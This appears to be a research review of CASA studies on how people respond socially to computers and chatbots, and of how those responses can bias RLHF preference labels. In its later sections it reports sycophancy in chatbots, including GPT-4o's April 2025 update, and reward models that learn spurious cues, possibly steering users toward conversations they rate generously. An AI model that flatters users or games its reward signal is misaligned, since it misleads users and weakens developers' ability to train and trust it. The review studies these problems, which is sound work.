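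Similarity between people and their AI partners explains little of this. Women cooperated more with female partners than with male ones (61 to 44 per cent), but so did men (48 to 36 per cent). If people preferred partners like themselves, men would have favoured male ones. A stereotype that women are more cooperative fits both results better.

The experiment probably made gender more prominent than it is in ordinary chatbot use. Each participant met all eight combinations of labels in quick succession, and little else changed from one partner to the next. The researchers had also told participants that each bot chose its own gender identity at the end of its training, which people are rarely told about commercial chatbots.

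People may also apply gender stereotypes more when a machine disappoints them. Cui and Yasseri (2025), in *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, put 556 Americans into teams of three to identify a robber in a cartoon. A manager then awarded one member of each team a 50-pence bonus. The manager was described as human or AI, and as male, female or of unspecified gender. Participants believed the bonus went to the best performer, but the choice was random.

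People who won the bonus rated their manager as more trustworthy, competent and fair. Winners were particularly positive about male managers, whether human or AI, while losers were particularly negative about female managers, especially AI ones. The evidence for these gender differences is much weaker than the evidence for the effect of winning, because the groups compared were small. With six kinds of manager and one winner per team, there were only about 31 winners for each kind, and Cui and Yasseri analysed men and women separately.

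People therefore still stereotype machines by gender in some ways, but the specific effect from 1997 has weakened or disappeared. Research on language models still lacks a test in which people rate the quality of identical answers under different names or voices.

### Sharing a result with a computer

In an experiment published in 1996, Nass and colleagues tested whether a shared label or a shared evaluation would make people feel they were on a team with a computer. To test the label, they assigned some of the 56 students to a "blue team" with a "blue computer" and called the others "blue individuals" working with a "green computer". To test the shared evaluation, they told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer and the rest that only their own work would count.

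Each student ranked 12 items by their importance for surviving in a desert, discussed them with the computer and then ranked them again. The computer derived its own ranking from the student's by a fixed rule. For example, if the student ranked an item second, the computer ranked it fifth. Every student therefore faced the same amount of disagreement, and the computer gave them all identical information.

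Students who expected the same evaluation as the computer felt more like part of a team, thought they were more similar to it and found its information friendlier. They also rated the information higher, by about 0.8 standard deviations, and moved their rankings further towards the computer's, by about 0.9, as estimated from the test statistics. The team label had no significant effect on any measure.

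Psychologists had found that a label alone could make people more open to influence from human teammates, so the experiment contradicted one prediction while supporting another. Nass and colleagues argued that the experiment was sensitive enough to trust the null result, because the test statistics for the label were so low. But with 56 people, the margin of error was about half a standard deviation either way, so a moderate effect is still possible.

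The effect of the shared result may also be partly practical rather than social. Students who expected to receive the same mark as the computer had a reason to take its information seriously and agree on an answer with it, while those who expected a mark for their own work had a reason to show independence.

*The Effects of the Media Equation on Children* (Chiasson, 2004), a master's thesis, tested the same idea with children and adults, again using a desert survival problem and a blue computer. It also tested praise and politeness. It found little evidence of media equation effects in children, although its advice to designers lists team formation among the things that influence children's behaviour. The children responded positively whatever the computer did, which left little room for a social cue to raise their ratings.

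Recent studies with language models resemble the team experiment but do not repeat it. Anwar and Georgalos had people play repeated games with GPT-5.2, but everyone's earnings depended on what the AI did, so there was no comparison with people who had nothing at stake. Zhou and colleagues found that people follow machines about as readily as humans, but this does not show whether people follow either more closely when they share an outcome with it.

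The computer-teammate effect therefore lacks an adequate modern test. Researchers would need to give all participants the same advice from a language model, tell only some of them that they share its score, and vary a team name separately. Chatbots often use team language, such as suggesting that "we" look at a problem together. The 1996 result suggests that this wording would have little effect unless the user also stands to gain or lose from the chatbot's performance.

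### When raters and users are different people

None of these experiments collected preference data, so the following is an inference about training. Unlike most other biases, similarity-attraction has no fixed direction. Raters would favour answers that are as assertive or tentative as they are, so the overall result depends on how many raters of each kind there are.

Suppose that raters compare two equally good answers, one assertive and one tentative, and that each rater chooses the answer in their own style 60 per cent of the time. If 70 per cent of the raters are assertive, the share of comparisons that the assertive answer wins is

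0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

A reward model that fits the Bradley–Terry formula to these choices would score the assertive answer about 0.16 higher. If only 30 per cent of the chatbot's users were assertive, users as a whole would choose the assertive answer 46 per cent of the time, so training would move the chatbot slightly towards a style that they like less overall. If the raters had been evenly divided, their preferences would have cancelled out.

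The 60 per cent figure is only an illustration, and preferring one's own style is not necessarily a mistake. If people enjoy brisk answers more, a chatbot that gives them brisk answers serves them better. The competence effect from 1995, in which people thought a computer knew more because it talked like them, would be a more serious problem. Raters who made that error would score answers as better when only the manner differed, and users with other manners would not benefit.

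A mixed group of raters can balance out people's preference for machines similar to themselves, but people of different backgrounds can share the same stereotypes. Both men and women cooperated more with female-labelled machines, for example, so recruiting equal numbers of each would not have removed that bias.

Raters and users may also differ in what they have at stake. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a tax return depends on the answer, much like the students who shared an evaluation with the computer. A paid rater usually receives the same fee whether the answer is right or wrong. If the 1996 effect still holds, the user would be more inclined than the rater to trust the answer and think well of it, even if they had identical backgrounds.

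## Why have some social responses lasted and others faded?

Some of the social responses that Nass and his colleagues reported have lasted since the 1990s, and others have faded. People still think better of a chatbot that takes their side, and they follow a machine's advice about as readily as a person's. But Heyselaar found no politeness bonus when she repeated the desktop experiment, and listeners no longer seem to judge a synthetic voice's expertise by its gender. Four explanations of why people respond socially to machines lead to different predictions about which responses should last.

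### Four explanations

CASA began with the cue explanation, which is that a machine's social cues trigger habitual social responses, whatever the user believes about the machine. If this is right, the responses should last as long as machines give these cues and grow stronger as machines become more human-like. Telling people that a reply came from an AI should make little difference.

According to the novelty explanation, which Heyselaar favours for politeness, people fall back on social habits when a technology is so new that they have no other way of dealing with it. These habits should fade as the technology becomes familiar. That could happen over weeks, as one person gets used to one chatbot, or over decades, as a society gets used to computers.

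According to the belief explanation, the response depends on how strongly people believe that somebody is there. For example, people feel guilty only if they think they have harmed someone, and they may feel comforted only if they think someone cares. The same words should therefore have less effect when people think that a machine produced them. The strong form of this explanation contradicts CASA, but a weaker form, in which belief adds to a response that cues have already triggered, is compatible with it.

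Gambino and colleagues proposed a further explanation, that people have learned habits specific to machines. They accept that people often respond to machines without thinking, but doubt that the scripts people follow must come from dealing with other people. The share of American households with a computer rose from less than 40 per cent in 1997 to over 80 per cent in 2016, so people have had a lot of practice. Someone who gives a voice assistant a bare command may be following a script as automatically as someone who thanks a waiter. On this view, people can treat machines and humans differently without thinking about the difference.

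| Explanation | Same words, labelled AI instead of human | More human-like cues | More experience with machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues | Little change | Stronger response | Little change |
| Novelty | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Weaker response |
| Belief | Weaker response | Stronger only if people start to think somebody is there | Weaker response if experience removes the belief |
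| Machine habits | A different response, in either direction | Depends on the habit | A response that changes and then settles |

People could respond for several of these reasons at once. The machine-habit explanation is the hardest to refute because almost any difference between how people treat machines and how they treat each other could count as a learned habit.

### Liking a better answer is not a social response

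Someone who rates a chatbot highly because its answer was clear and correct is not treating it as a social actor. Such ratings are easy to confuse with social responses because human-like features often change an answer's content as well as its manner. For example, a sympathetic reply about a break-up may also contain better advice.

Researchers can separate manner from quality by varying them independently. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, using a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0. They instructed it to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and of competence. Fifty-eight people, who all knew they were talking to an AI, tried all nine combinations and rated each on seven-point scales. The conversations were about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships.

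People trusted the chatbot mostly for being good at its job, and they did not need to see it as human to do so. Raising its competence from minimal to maximal increased trust by 2.3 points and usefulness by 3.0, but had no significant effect on how human it seemed. Raising warmth across its full range increased perceived human-likeness by 1.3 points, trust by 0.6 and usefulness by 0.5. The exact ratio between the effects means little, since it depends on how bad the researchers made the least competent version.

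The half-point that warmth added to usefulness ratings is the best candidate for a social response, because the competence instructions were held constant and there was no sign that the effect depended on whether the chatbot was competent. But warmth may be part of a good answer when the subject is a relationship. Questions about biology or history would give a cleaner test, because a friendly tone cannot make an answer about cells more correct.

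An even stricter method keeps the words identical and changes only what people believe about their source, so any difference in the ratings must come from that belief. The reverse design measures how much people like the text itself by changing the words and keeping the stated source the same.

### The same words from a person or an AI

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) used both designs. In the study, 492 German university students spent about 15 minutes exchanging written answers with a partner, a procedure psychologists use to make strangers feel close quickly. Some pairs answered small-talk questions and others more personal ones, such as what they valued most in a friendship. The students then rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two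 circles that overlapped to different degrees.

Participants received answers that had been written in advance. Six people had written theirs in a laboratory, and the language model PaLM 2 had written answers for six fictional students. When participants thought they were dealing with a person, the personal questions left them feeling closer to the AI's characters (4.48 points) than to the real people (3.85). After small talk, they felt closer to the real people, but the difference was not statistically significant.

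These participants believed their partner was human, so this result is about writing rather than how people treat machines. The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who wrote this way. Participants also disclosed slightly more when their partner disclosed more. The comparison between human and AI writing used only 12 sets of answers, so a few unusually reserved or open writers could have affected it considerably.

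The CASA claim depends on how participants responded when they thought their partner was an AI. Closeness still rose by about one point during the exchange, but it ended at 3.72, compared with 4.17 when participants thought their partner was human. Participants read the same answers under both labels, so the gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation must come from the label. This result fits the weaker form of the belief explanation, in which people respond to the words whoever they think wrote them, but respond somewhat more if they think it was a person.

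Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people were less motivated to engage with an AI, because they wrote shorter replies to it, averaging 182 words against 198 for a human. But feeling less close may itself lead people to write less. Judging by the reported increases, participants already felt about 0.27 points less close to the supposed AI before the personal questions began, when they had read only its name, age, home town and subject of study. More than half of the final gap therefore probably came from an attitude that people brought with them. The conversation itself built nearly as much closeness when the partner was labelled an AI as when it was labelled a human.

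The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which is more than the data establish. Judging by the averages, the AI's lead shrank from 0.63 points under the human label to less than 0.1 under the AI label. But the test of whether the label changed the lead was not significant (p = 0.155), so the difference could be chance. The AI label may also have made the answers seem absurd, because an AI that poses as a 25-year-old student and describes its most treasured memory is obviously making it up. Commercial chatbots seldom claim to have a human past.

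Labels have a similar effect on perceived empathy. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which more than 6,000 participants received AI-written replies to their own emotional experiences. Participants rated the replies as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written them. The effect held across different language models, reply lengths and delays. Participants who suspected that their supposed human partner had used AI also found the replies less empathic.

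An independent replication of one of the nine studies succeeded. It was a class project by Zhao (2025), *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*. Participants described a recent emotional experience and then waited for a minute, supposedly while another participant or an AI wrote a reply. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the replies. Labeling a reply as human raised perceived empathy by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original. Zhao analyzed data from 272 people, which gives a margin of error of about 0.24 either way, so the difference from the original is not evidence of a larger effect. Zhao did not reproduce the finding about suspected AI help, though that effect could easily go undetected in a sample of this size.

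Replies labelled as AI still averaged more than 8 out of 10 for empathy in the replication, so participants did not dismiss them. The label significantly affected whether a reply seemed to share the writer's feelings and to care, but had a smaller, non-significant effect on whether it seemed to understand. This pattern is reasonable for people who think a machine can understand a situation without feeling anything about it. Part of the label effect may therefore reflect a factual judgment about what a machine can feel, rather than a sign that people have stopped responding socially.

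The label "AI" or "human" also carries information about quality. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 estimates of how consumers respond to AI compared with humans. On average, people responded 0.21 standard deviations less favourably to AI. The accompanying analysis, *Descriptive Statistics*, found a gap of 0.27 when the human was an expert and almost exactly zero when the human was not. Much of the aversion therefore seems to come from expecting experts to do better work, since people who simply disliked dealing with a machine should have preferred non-experts to AI as well.

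### Does a more human-like chatbot get a stronger response?

People respond somewhat more favourably to text chatbots that seem more human, as the cue explanation predicts. In *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, Klein (2025) pooled experiments in which researchers gave chatbots more or fewer human-like features and measured users' attitudes, perceptions, emotions, rapport, trust or behaviour. Across 800 estimates from 41,642 participants, the average effect was 0.36 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.27 to 0.44). If one user were picked at random from each group, the one with the more human-like chatbot would respond more favourably about 60% of the time.

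Klein reports that the size of the improvement varied with the kind of response and the circumstances, so the average of 0.36 is a poor guide to any particular case. The average also combines people's impressions of a chatbot with their behavior toward it. A chatbot that uses a first name and jokes will probably seem more sociable, but that alone doesn't show that people treat it more kindly or rate its answers more generously.

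A reliable effect of cues is only moderate evidence for the cue explanation. Human-like features could work by triggering a habit, by leading some people to feel that somebody is there, or by making a chatbot more pleasant to use, as when it answers sympathetically. Experiments that change only the cues cannot separate these possibilities. They would also need to change the label and include a feature, such as a name or an icon, that doesn't affect the answer.

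A comparison with human partners would also help, but how to interpret it depends on the question. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues point out in *Automated Versus Human Agents* (2026) that customers respond better to virtual assistants with names, but also to human employees who use their names. A feature that helps both equally doesn't affect a company's choice between staff and machines, but it would support CASA, because it would mean that the same social rule applies to both.

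People's social response to a chatbot levels off as the chatbot becomes warmer. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, going from minimal to medium warmth raised perceived human-likeness by 1.0 point, but going from medium to maximal added 0.3, which was not significant. Trust followed the same pattern. This is compatible with Lombard and Xu's distinction between primary cues, each of which can evoke a social response alone, and secondary cues, which cannot. If a chatbot's responsiveness is enough to trigger the social response, extra friendliness would add little to it.

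Gelbrich and colleagues' evidence is less favourable to the cue explanation. They pooled 943 estimates from studies that compared human staff with robots, chatbots or algorithms. A stronger impression of dealing with a human-like being clearly helped only one of the three kinds of machine, and could be irrelevant or harmful for the others. A stronger impression of dealing with a machine helped all three. Customers were also more sceptical of machines than of people, but chose them and bought from them just as readily.

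People may have learned from experience to value machines for their speed, reliability and constant availability, which would fit the machine-habit explanation. But customers may instead be judging correctly what machines do well, without following any script. Buying from a chatbot is also a weak test of social behaviour, because someone who wants a train ticket has the same reason to buy it from a machine as from a clerk.

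### What changes as people get used to machines?

If the novelty explanation is right, repeating an experiment from a few years ago should now give weaker results. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) reports a near-replication of a 2019 experiment by Liebrecht and Van der Weegen on chatbots that write in an informal, personal style (a "conversational human voice"). The style still made the chatbot seem more socially present, which improved people's attitude to the brand. But the effects were generally smaller than in 2019, and the style had no significant overall effect on how warm or competent the chatbot seemed.

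Familiarity may explain the smaller effects. Another possible reason is that published effects often shrink when somebody repeats the experiment, because journals favour striking first results. A third is that people now expect every chatbot to be chatty, so an informal style no longer stands out. Only familiarity is a novelty explanation. The third is closer to a learned expectation about machines, and comparing results from two dates cannot distinguish it from familiarity.

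Research on aversion to AI suggests that people's responses to AI have become more like their responses to humans as AI has become more familiar, which is the opposite of what a novelty effect would predict. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, people responded less favourably to AI than to humans by 0.42 standard deviations in studies from 2015 to 2019, but by only 0.12 in studies from 2020 onwards. By then, the gap had disappeared for judgments such as competence but was still 0.17 for feelings.

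Those figures call for some caution because the studies end in 2023, almost half were about algorithms, and the tasks studied differed between periods. AI also improved over those years, so some of the change in perceived competence may be accurate. Even so, *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, 2026) describes unfamiliarity as a reason customers react worse to machines, whereas the novelty explanation assumes that unfamiliarity makes people friendlier. Both could be right about different responses, since people may be polite to an unfamiliar machine and also reluctant to rely on it.

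Studies that follow the same people over time avoid comparing different generations of users, but their results conflict. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes an experiment by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people had seven short chats with Mitsuku, a rule-based chatbot, over three weeks. The participants came to like Mitsuku less and told it less about themselves. In a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, people who talked daily to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about social and emotional matters became more attached to their chatbot.

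If novelty were the main reason for social responses, attachment should have faded in both studies. More likely, people lose interest in a chatbot that keeps misunderstanding them or repeating itself, and Mitsuku was much worse at conversation than the later models. However, the two studies measured different things, and only Chandra and colleagues gave people emotional subjects to discuss. Attachment also doesn't have to be a social habit carried over from dealing with people, since someone can become attached to a useful routine.

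Guingrich and Graziano's own experiment is better evidence of who responds socially than of whether the response fades. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games, and 155 finished. In the chatbot group, people who had wanted company more at the start attributed more human qualities to Replika, with a correlation of 0.34 after one week, 0.45 after two and 0.38 after three.

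These steady correlations show that the same kind of person kept seeing Replika as more human, but the impression itself could have weakened if everyone's scores fell together. The correlations do count against a purely cue-based explanation, in which a person's need for company should not matter. Four weeks after the experiment, only 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group said they had kept using Replika, compared with 40 of 65 who had kept playing the games. Most of the chatbot group evidently did not find Replika hard to give up, though people can stop using a chatbot for many reasons besides a weaker social response.

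Players also attributed some mental qualities to the word games, perhaps because they thought of them as opponents. Whatever the object, a few people may say on a questionnaire that it is conscious or can feel pain, so researchers who want to know whether a social response has faded would do better to measure behavior, using the same method each time.

### Matching the explanations to the responses

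The belief explanation fits generosity and guilt best. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people can behave towards machines much as they do towards humans while feeling less moral concern for the machines. That makes sense if people can follow a machine's good advice without thinking it can experience anything, but must think it can in order to feel they have wronged it. Belief might also explain why the Japanese players in Karpus and colleagues' study felt guiltier about exploiting an AI than the American players did. To find out, researchers would have to ask players in both countries whether they thought the AI could lose anything, and check whether the answers predict how they played.

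Closeness and perceived empathy seem to depend on both the words and who people think wrote them. People respond to warm or personal words even when they know an AI wrote them, which fits the cue explanation, but they respond more when they think a person did. In these experiments, that difference is between a quarter and a half of a standard deviation. It could shrink as people get used to talking to AI, or grow if they come to associate friendly writing with machines.

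People's liking for affirmation seems to depend less on its source, since Cheng and colleagues found no significant evidence that affirmation worked better when it was labeled as human. The cue explanation predicts this pattern, and frequent use of agreeable chatbots has not obviously weakened this liking. But the same pattern would appear if the affirmation persuaded users that they were right, because a convincing argument is equally convincing from a person or a chatbot.

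Trust in a chatbot's advice may not need a social explanation. It follows competence much more closely than warmth, and people can rely on a chatbot for the same reason they rely on a calculator. So if trust stays high with more familiar machines, that is little evidence that CASA still holds.

It is unclear from the evidence whether politeness in ratings faded as the novelty wore off or was overestimated in the first place. Users may also have learned that a request for feedback comes from a company rather than the computer, which would be a habit specific to dealing with machines.

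Blunt messages to chatbots, and the apparent disappearance of the stereotype about male and female expertise, also look like learned habits, but bluntness could equally be a conscious decision not to be courteous to software. An experiment could test this by distracting some users. If people have to make an effort to suppress the habits they use with each other, distracted users should become more courteous towards a chatbot. If bluntness has become automatic, they should stay as blunt or become blunter.

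## Which social responses can get into a preference label?

A person can respond socially to a chatbot without affecting how anyone trains it. For example, someone who is too polite to criticise it may rate every answer generously, which doesn't show which answer is better. Whether a social response gets into training depends on what the rater records and perhaps on whether the rater wrote the prompt. Few studies have measured both the response and the label, so much of what follows is inference from how developers collect labels.

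### What a comparison removes

Suppose that a rater's opinion of an answer has three parts:

rating = q + c + b

Here q is the quality of the answer as the rater sees it. General leniency, c, is a bonus the rater gives equally to every answer from a machine. Response-specific bias, b, is a bonus for a social feature of one answer, such as agreement or praise, and is negative if the feature annoys the rater. This is a simplified model, not a finding from any study, and nobody can observe the three parts separately.

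If the rater compares answers A and B to the same prompt, the choice depends on the difference between the ratings:

(q of A + c + b of A) − (q of B + c + b of B) = (q of A − q of B) + (b of A − b of B)

The leniency cancels out, however large it is, but the response-specific bias does not. If the two answers are equally good and only A has a bias of 0.4 in its favour, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a chance of winning of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 60 per cent. Bias can also make a worse answer look closer to a better one: if B's quality is higher by 1, A should win 27 per cent of the time, but with the bias it wins 35 per cent.

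Reward models learn only from differences between answers' scores, so OpenAI's researchers could shift a reward model's whole scale to make answers written by people average zero. They explain this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on the company's InstructGPT models.

Real votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models, show a similar pattern. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change over that period. Votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1 per cent, and for the same pair their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024, the period with the most votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Visitors had become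 stricter without changing which model they preferred. Chen and colleagues attribute this to standards that rose as better models appeared, so the finding is evidence about how leniency affects comparisons, not about politeness.

The politeness that Nass, Moon and Carney measured belongs mostly to c, because a rater who compares two answers usually gets both from the same machine, or from machines that look the same. Agreement, praise and a familiar manner can differ between two answers, so they belong to b. Gratitude is harder to place because it may affect how many labels a person supplies. Fogg and Nass's participants did more work for a computer that had helped them, and if chatbot users do the same, the most satisfied users will supply the most labels. The data would then give too much weight to the tastes of people who already like the chatbot, even though no single label would be wrong.

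### Why scores and thumbs are different

When people rate a single answer with a score or a thumbs-up, their leniency stays in the label because there is no comparison with a second answer to cancel it out. How it affects training depends on what makes people lenient.

Leniency that depends only on the prompt does not change which answer training favours for that prompt. Suppose people rate answers 0.5 higher when they ask about a bereavement than when they ask about a spreadsheet. The reward model may learn to score every answer about bereavement 0.5 higher, but the chatbot can only choose between answers to the prompt it has received, and those all get the same bonus.

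Differences between generous and strict users also even out, as long as both groups rate a similar mix of answers. They may not if a chatbot adapts its style to each user. If generous users mostly get chatty answers, a reward model trained without information about the users will score chatty answers higher because of those users' generosity.

Even harmless leniency of this kind can distort comparisons between models. Suppose users of a friendly app rate a model with a quality of 1.0 and add 0.5 out of leniency, while people filling in a plain survey rate a model with a quality of 1.2 and add nothing. The worse model scores 1.5 and the better one 1.2. Ratings from different dates have the same problem. Chen and colleagues largely corrected for it by estimating how strict voters were each month from votes on other models that had not changed, which reduced the average drift from 1.40 to 0.19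 percentage points a month.

Leniency affects training when it varies with the answer. In the original politeness experiment, the computer praised its own teaching before asking for a rating. Suppose one chatbot answer ends with a claim to be thorough and a question about whether it helped. If people feel they should be nice in response, they will rate only that answer more leniently. This is a response-specific bias, and training will favour answers that end this way. Comparing two answers would not remove the bias unless both contained equal self-praise.

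In a long conversation, prompt and answer are harder to separate, because everything the chatbot has written becomes part of the next prompt. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots already in public use, lists several problems of this sort with models trained to predict thumbs ratings. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "have a good night" are common, so a model could wrongly treat these phrases as the reason for the approval. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, which taught the models to favour long answers over questions. The models also relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed one turn earlier.

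The developers also found that the ratio of positive to negative labels varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model could therefore predict the labels from the type of conversation instead of the quality of the answer. This would do no harm for any single prompt, by the argument about bereavement and spreadsheets, but a chatbot trained over whole conversations could learn to steer people towards the types of conversation they rate generously. The developers did not optimise directly for these predictions and used them only as extra scores when ranking candidate answers.

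Very generous ratings also carry less information. Suppose the chance of a thumbs-up follows the same logistic curve as the Bradley–Terry formula. With no leniency, a bias of 0.4 raises that chance from 50 to 60 per cent. With a leniency of 3, the same bias raises it only from about 95 to 97 per cent. Leniency also shrinks the effect of real quality differences on ratings, so developers need many more labels to detect them.

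### Five ways to collect labels

Developers and researchers use several procedures, which differ in how far they let general leniency through.

| Procedure | Who wrote the prompt | What the rater records | Does general leniency cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid workers in their own chats | The rater | A choice between two replies | Yes |
| People scoring their own conversations | The rater | A score for each answer | Only between answers to the same prompt |
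| Independent raters | Usually someone else | A ranking of several answers | Yes |
| Blind public comparison | The rater | A winner, a tie or "both are bad" | Yes, except for "both are bad" |
| Thumbs in a product | The rater | Approval or disapproval of one answer | No |

Some preference labels come from paid workers comparing replies in their own chats. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected its helpful-and-harmless data this way. Workers asked a model for help with any text-based task, saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. The conversation continued from that reply, typically with about four comparisons in all. Workers have some reason to prefer the more pleasant reply, because they have to keep talking to the model and any praise is addressed to them personally. But they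 may not care much about praise when they invented the task for pay.

Anthropic told the workers that "lying isn't helpful", which should have discouraged them from rewarding empty agreement. But it did not expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. At one stage, roughly 20 people had produced about 80 per cent of the data, so the social habits of a few individuals could have strongly influenced it. In a separate dataset, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of each pair. Whether they liked a friendly chatbot probably matters less there, because they were trying to make it misbehave.

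**People scoring their own conversations.** *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 language models. Each participant wrote an opening prompt, received up to four answers from different models, and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show participants the number. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers at each later turn.

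The researchers asked participants to hold some conversations about their values or about controversial subjects, so participants often expressed opinions that an answer could agree with. That makes a liking for agreement more plausible here than in conversations about a topic like spreadsheets. The models were told to limit answers to 50 words, which left less room for compliments.

Kirk and colleagues warn that scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are. Subtracting one answer's score from another's removes a person's general leniency, but not their habit of using more or less of the slider. Someone who uses its full length will record a larger gap than someone who stays near the middle, even if they feel equally strongly. This matters when developers train on the size of the gap as well as its direction, as Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) did in *What do Reward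 Models Memorize?*

**Independent raters.** About 40 contractors ranked answers for InstructGPT, mostly to prompts from OpenAI's customers. They compared four to nine answers at a time and were told to work out what the customer wanted. They were hardly conversing with the model, so gratitude and the pleasure of a compliment are unlikely to have affected their rankings. They could still have favoured a style like their own, or a supportive answer out of sympathy for the customer. During training, OpenAI also asked them to put helpfulness to the user first, which could have encouraged them to reward answers that agreed with the customer. The contractors were not entirely independent, because they wrote some of the early prompts themselves.

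Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful work may change which answers paid raters prefer. If raters' moods vary independently around a stable average, the effects act like noise and average out as labels accumulate. But if most raters are under strain for long periods and strain makes soothing answers more attractive, more labels will not remove the bias. They have no data on this hypothesis, but it fits the CASA prediction that people are worse at overriding social habits when they are tired, which would apply to a contractor late in a shift.

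**Blind public comparison.** On Chatbot Arena, visitors write any prompt they like and learn the models' names only after voting. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose comparisons over scores because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to grade by the same standard. Hiding the names prevents visitors from rewarding a chatbot that has served them well before, or a company they admire, but they can still prefer the answer that flatters them or takes their side. Conversations in the early data averaged only 1.3 turns, which leaves little time for a sense of relationship to develop.

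Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a product allow the widest range of social responses. The user knows the chatbot's name, may have talked to it for months, and rates one answer at a time. Politeness, gratitude and attachment can therefore affect the rating, along with agreement and praise. They can also affect whether the user gives a rating at all, since most users can ignore the button.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model on "love reactions", heart emojis that users could attach to an answer. The researchers chose hearts partly because they are unambiguously positive and correlate with users coming back. But a heart also expresses affection, so people may give it more often to warm answers than to merely correct ones. OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, and wrote in *Expanding on sycophancy*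 that this may have contributed to the model's sycophancy.

Some products avoid general leniency by occasionally showing two answers and asking the user to click the better one. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that nobody checks the quality of these clicks, and proposes a statistical method for estimating how attentive each user was. Careless clicking weakens both social bias and the evidence about quality. If 30 per cent of clicks are random, an answer that would have won 60 per cent of comparisons wins 57 per cent.

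### Does taking part make people more generous?

In author-coupled rating, the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, while in independent rating someone else does. Several studies have compared people who took part in a conversation with people who only read or heard it.

People who take part in a conversation with a chatbot often seem to rate it more generously than people who only observe it. In *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020), experts gave far fewer top marks than users did to conversations from the Alexa Prize, a competition for social chatbots, but the experts may have had higher standards. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026) is better evidence, because the AI's answers were the same for both groups. People who spoke with the AI while software altered their voice rated harmless answers higher than observers did for acceptability (3.73 against 3.27)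 and trust (3.51 against 3.06). This looks like general leniency, which would cancel out if raters compared two answers.

Participants and outside readers may also disagree about which conversations were good. In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) had outside readers rate conversations in which people had acted out emotional situations with four older chatbots. The readers' ratings correlated only weakly (0.32) with the participants' own ratings. But the readers hardly agreed with each other either, so much of the mismatch could be noise. The two groups' average scores for the chatbots correlated at 0.97, which suggests that readers can identify the better system even when they misjudge individual conversations. The rank correlation was lower, at 0.61, and was not statistically significant with so few averages to compare.

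Outside readers seem to miss one social feature of a conversation, the similarity between user and chatbot. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) collected 314 conversations with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. Users who thought the chatbot's style resembled their own also liked the conversation more, with correlations of 0.75 for emotional conversations and 0.67 for factual ones. Outside readers' judgments of similarity correlated only weakly with users' preferences. Users may have noticed a resemblance that readers could not see, or they may have liked the chatbot first and then felt that it was like them. The second explanation is quite likely because users answered both questions in the same questionnaire.

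None of these studies shows whether writing the prompt makes raters more likely to prefer responses that agree with them. For training, this question matters more than whether participants give generous ratings overall.

### The author-coupling conjecture

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that author-coupled rating produces more sycophantic reward models and chatbots than independent rating does. They give two reasons why a rater might prefer an answer that agrees with the prompt to one that corrects it. The rater may think agreement is kinder to the user, even without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief and favour the answer that matches it. They call the second reason self-agreement, and their conjecture rests on it because people who write a false belief into a prompt usually hold that belief, whereas an independent rater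 may not.

An invented example shows when this would matter. Suppose that raters who share a user's false belief choose the agreeing answer 70 per cent of the time, and that other raters choose it 35 per cent of the time. If all the authors hold the belief, they choose agreement in 70 per cent of comparisons. If 30 per cent of independent raters hold it, their figure is

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.455

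The users' own labels would teach a reward model to favour agreement, and the independent raters' labels would teach it to favour correction. But if 90 per cent of the independent raters shared the user's false belief, the independent raters as a group would choose agreement 66.5 per cent of the time, almost as often as the users. Self-agreement should therefore make the largest difference for beliefs that only the user holds, such as a belief about who was to blame for a quarrel, and little difference for popular misconceptions.

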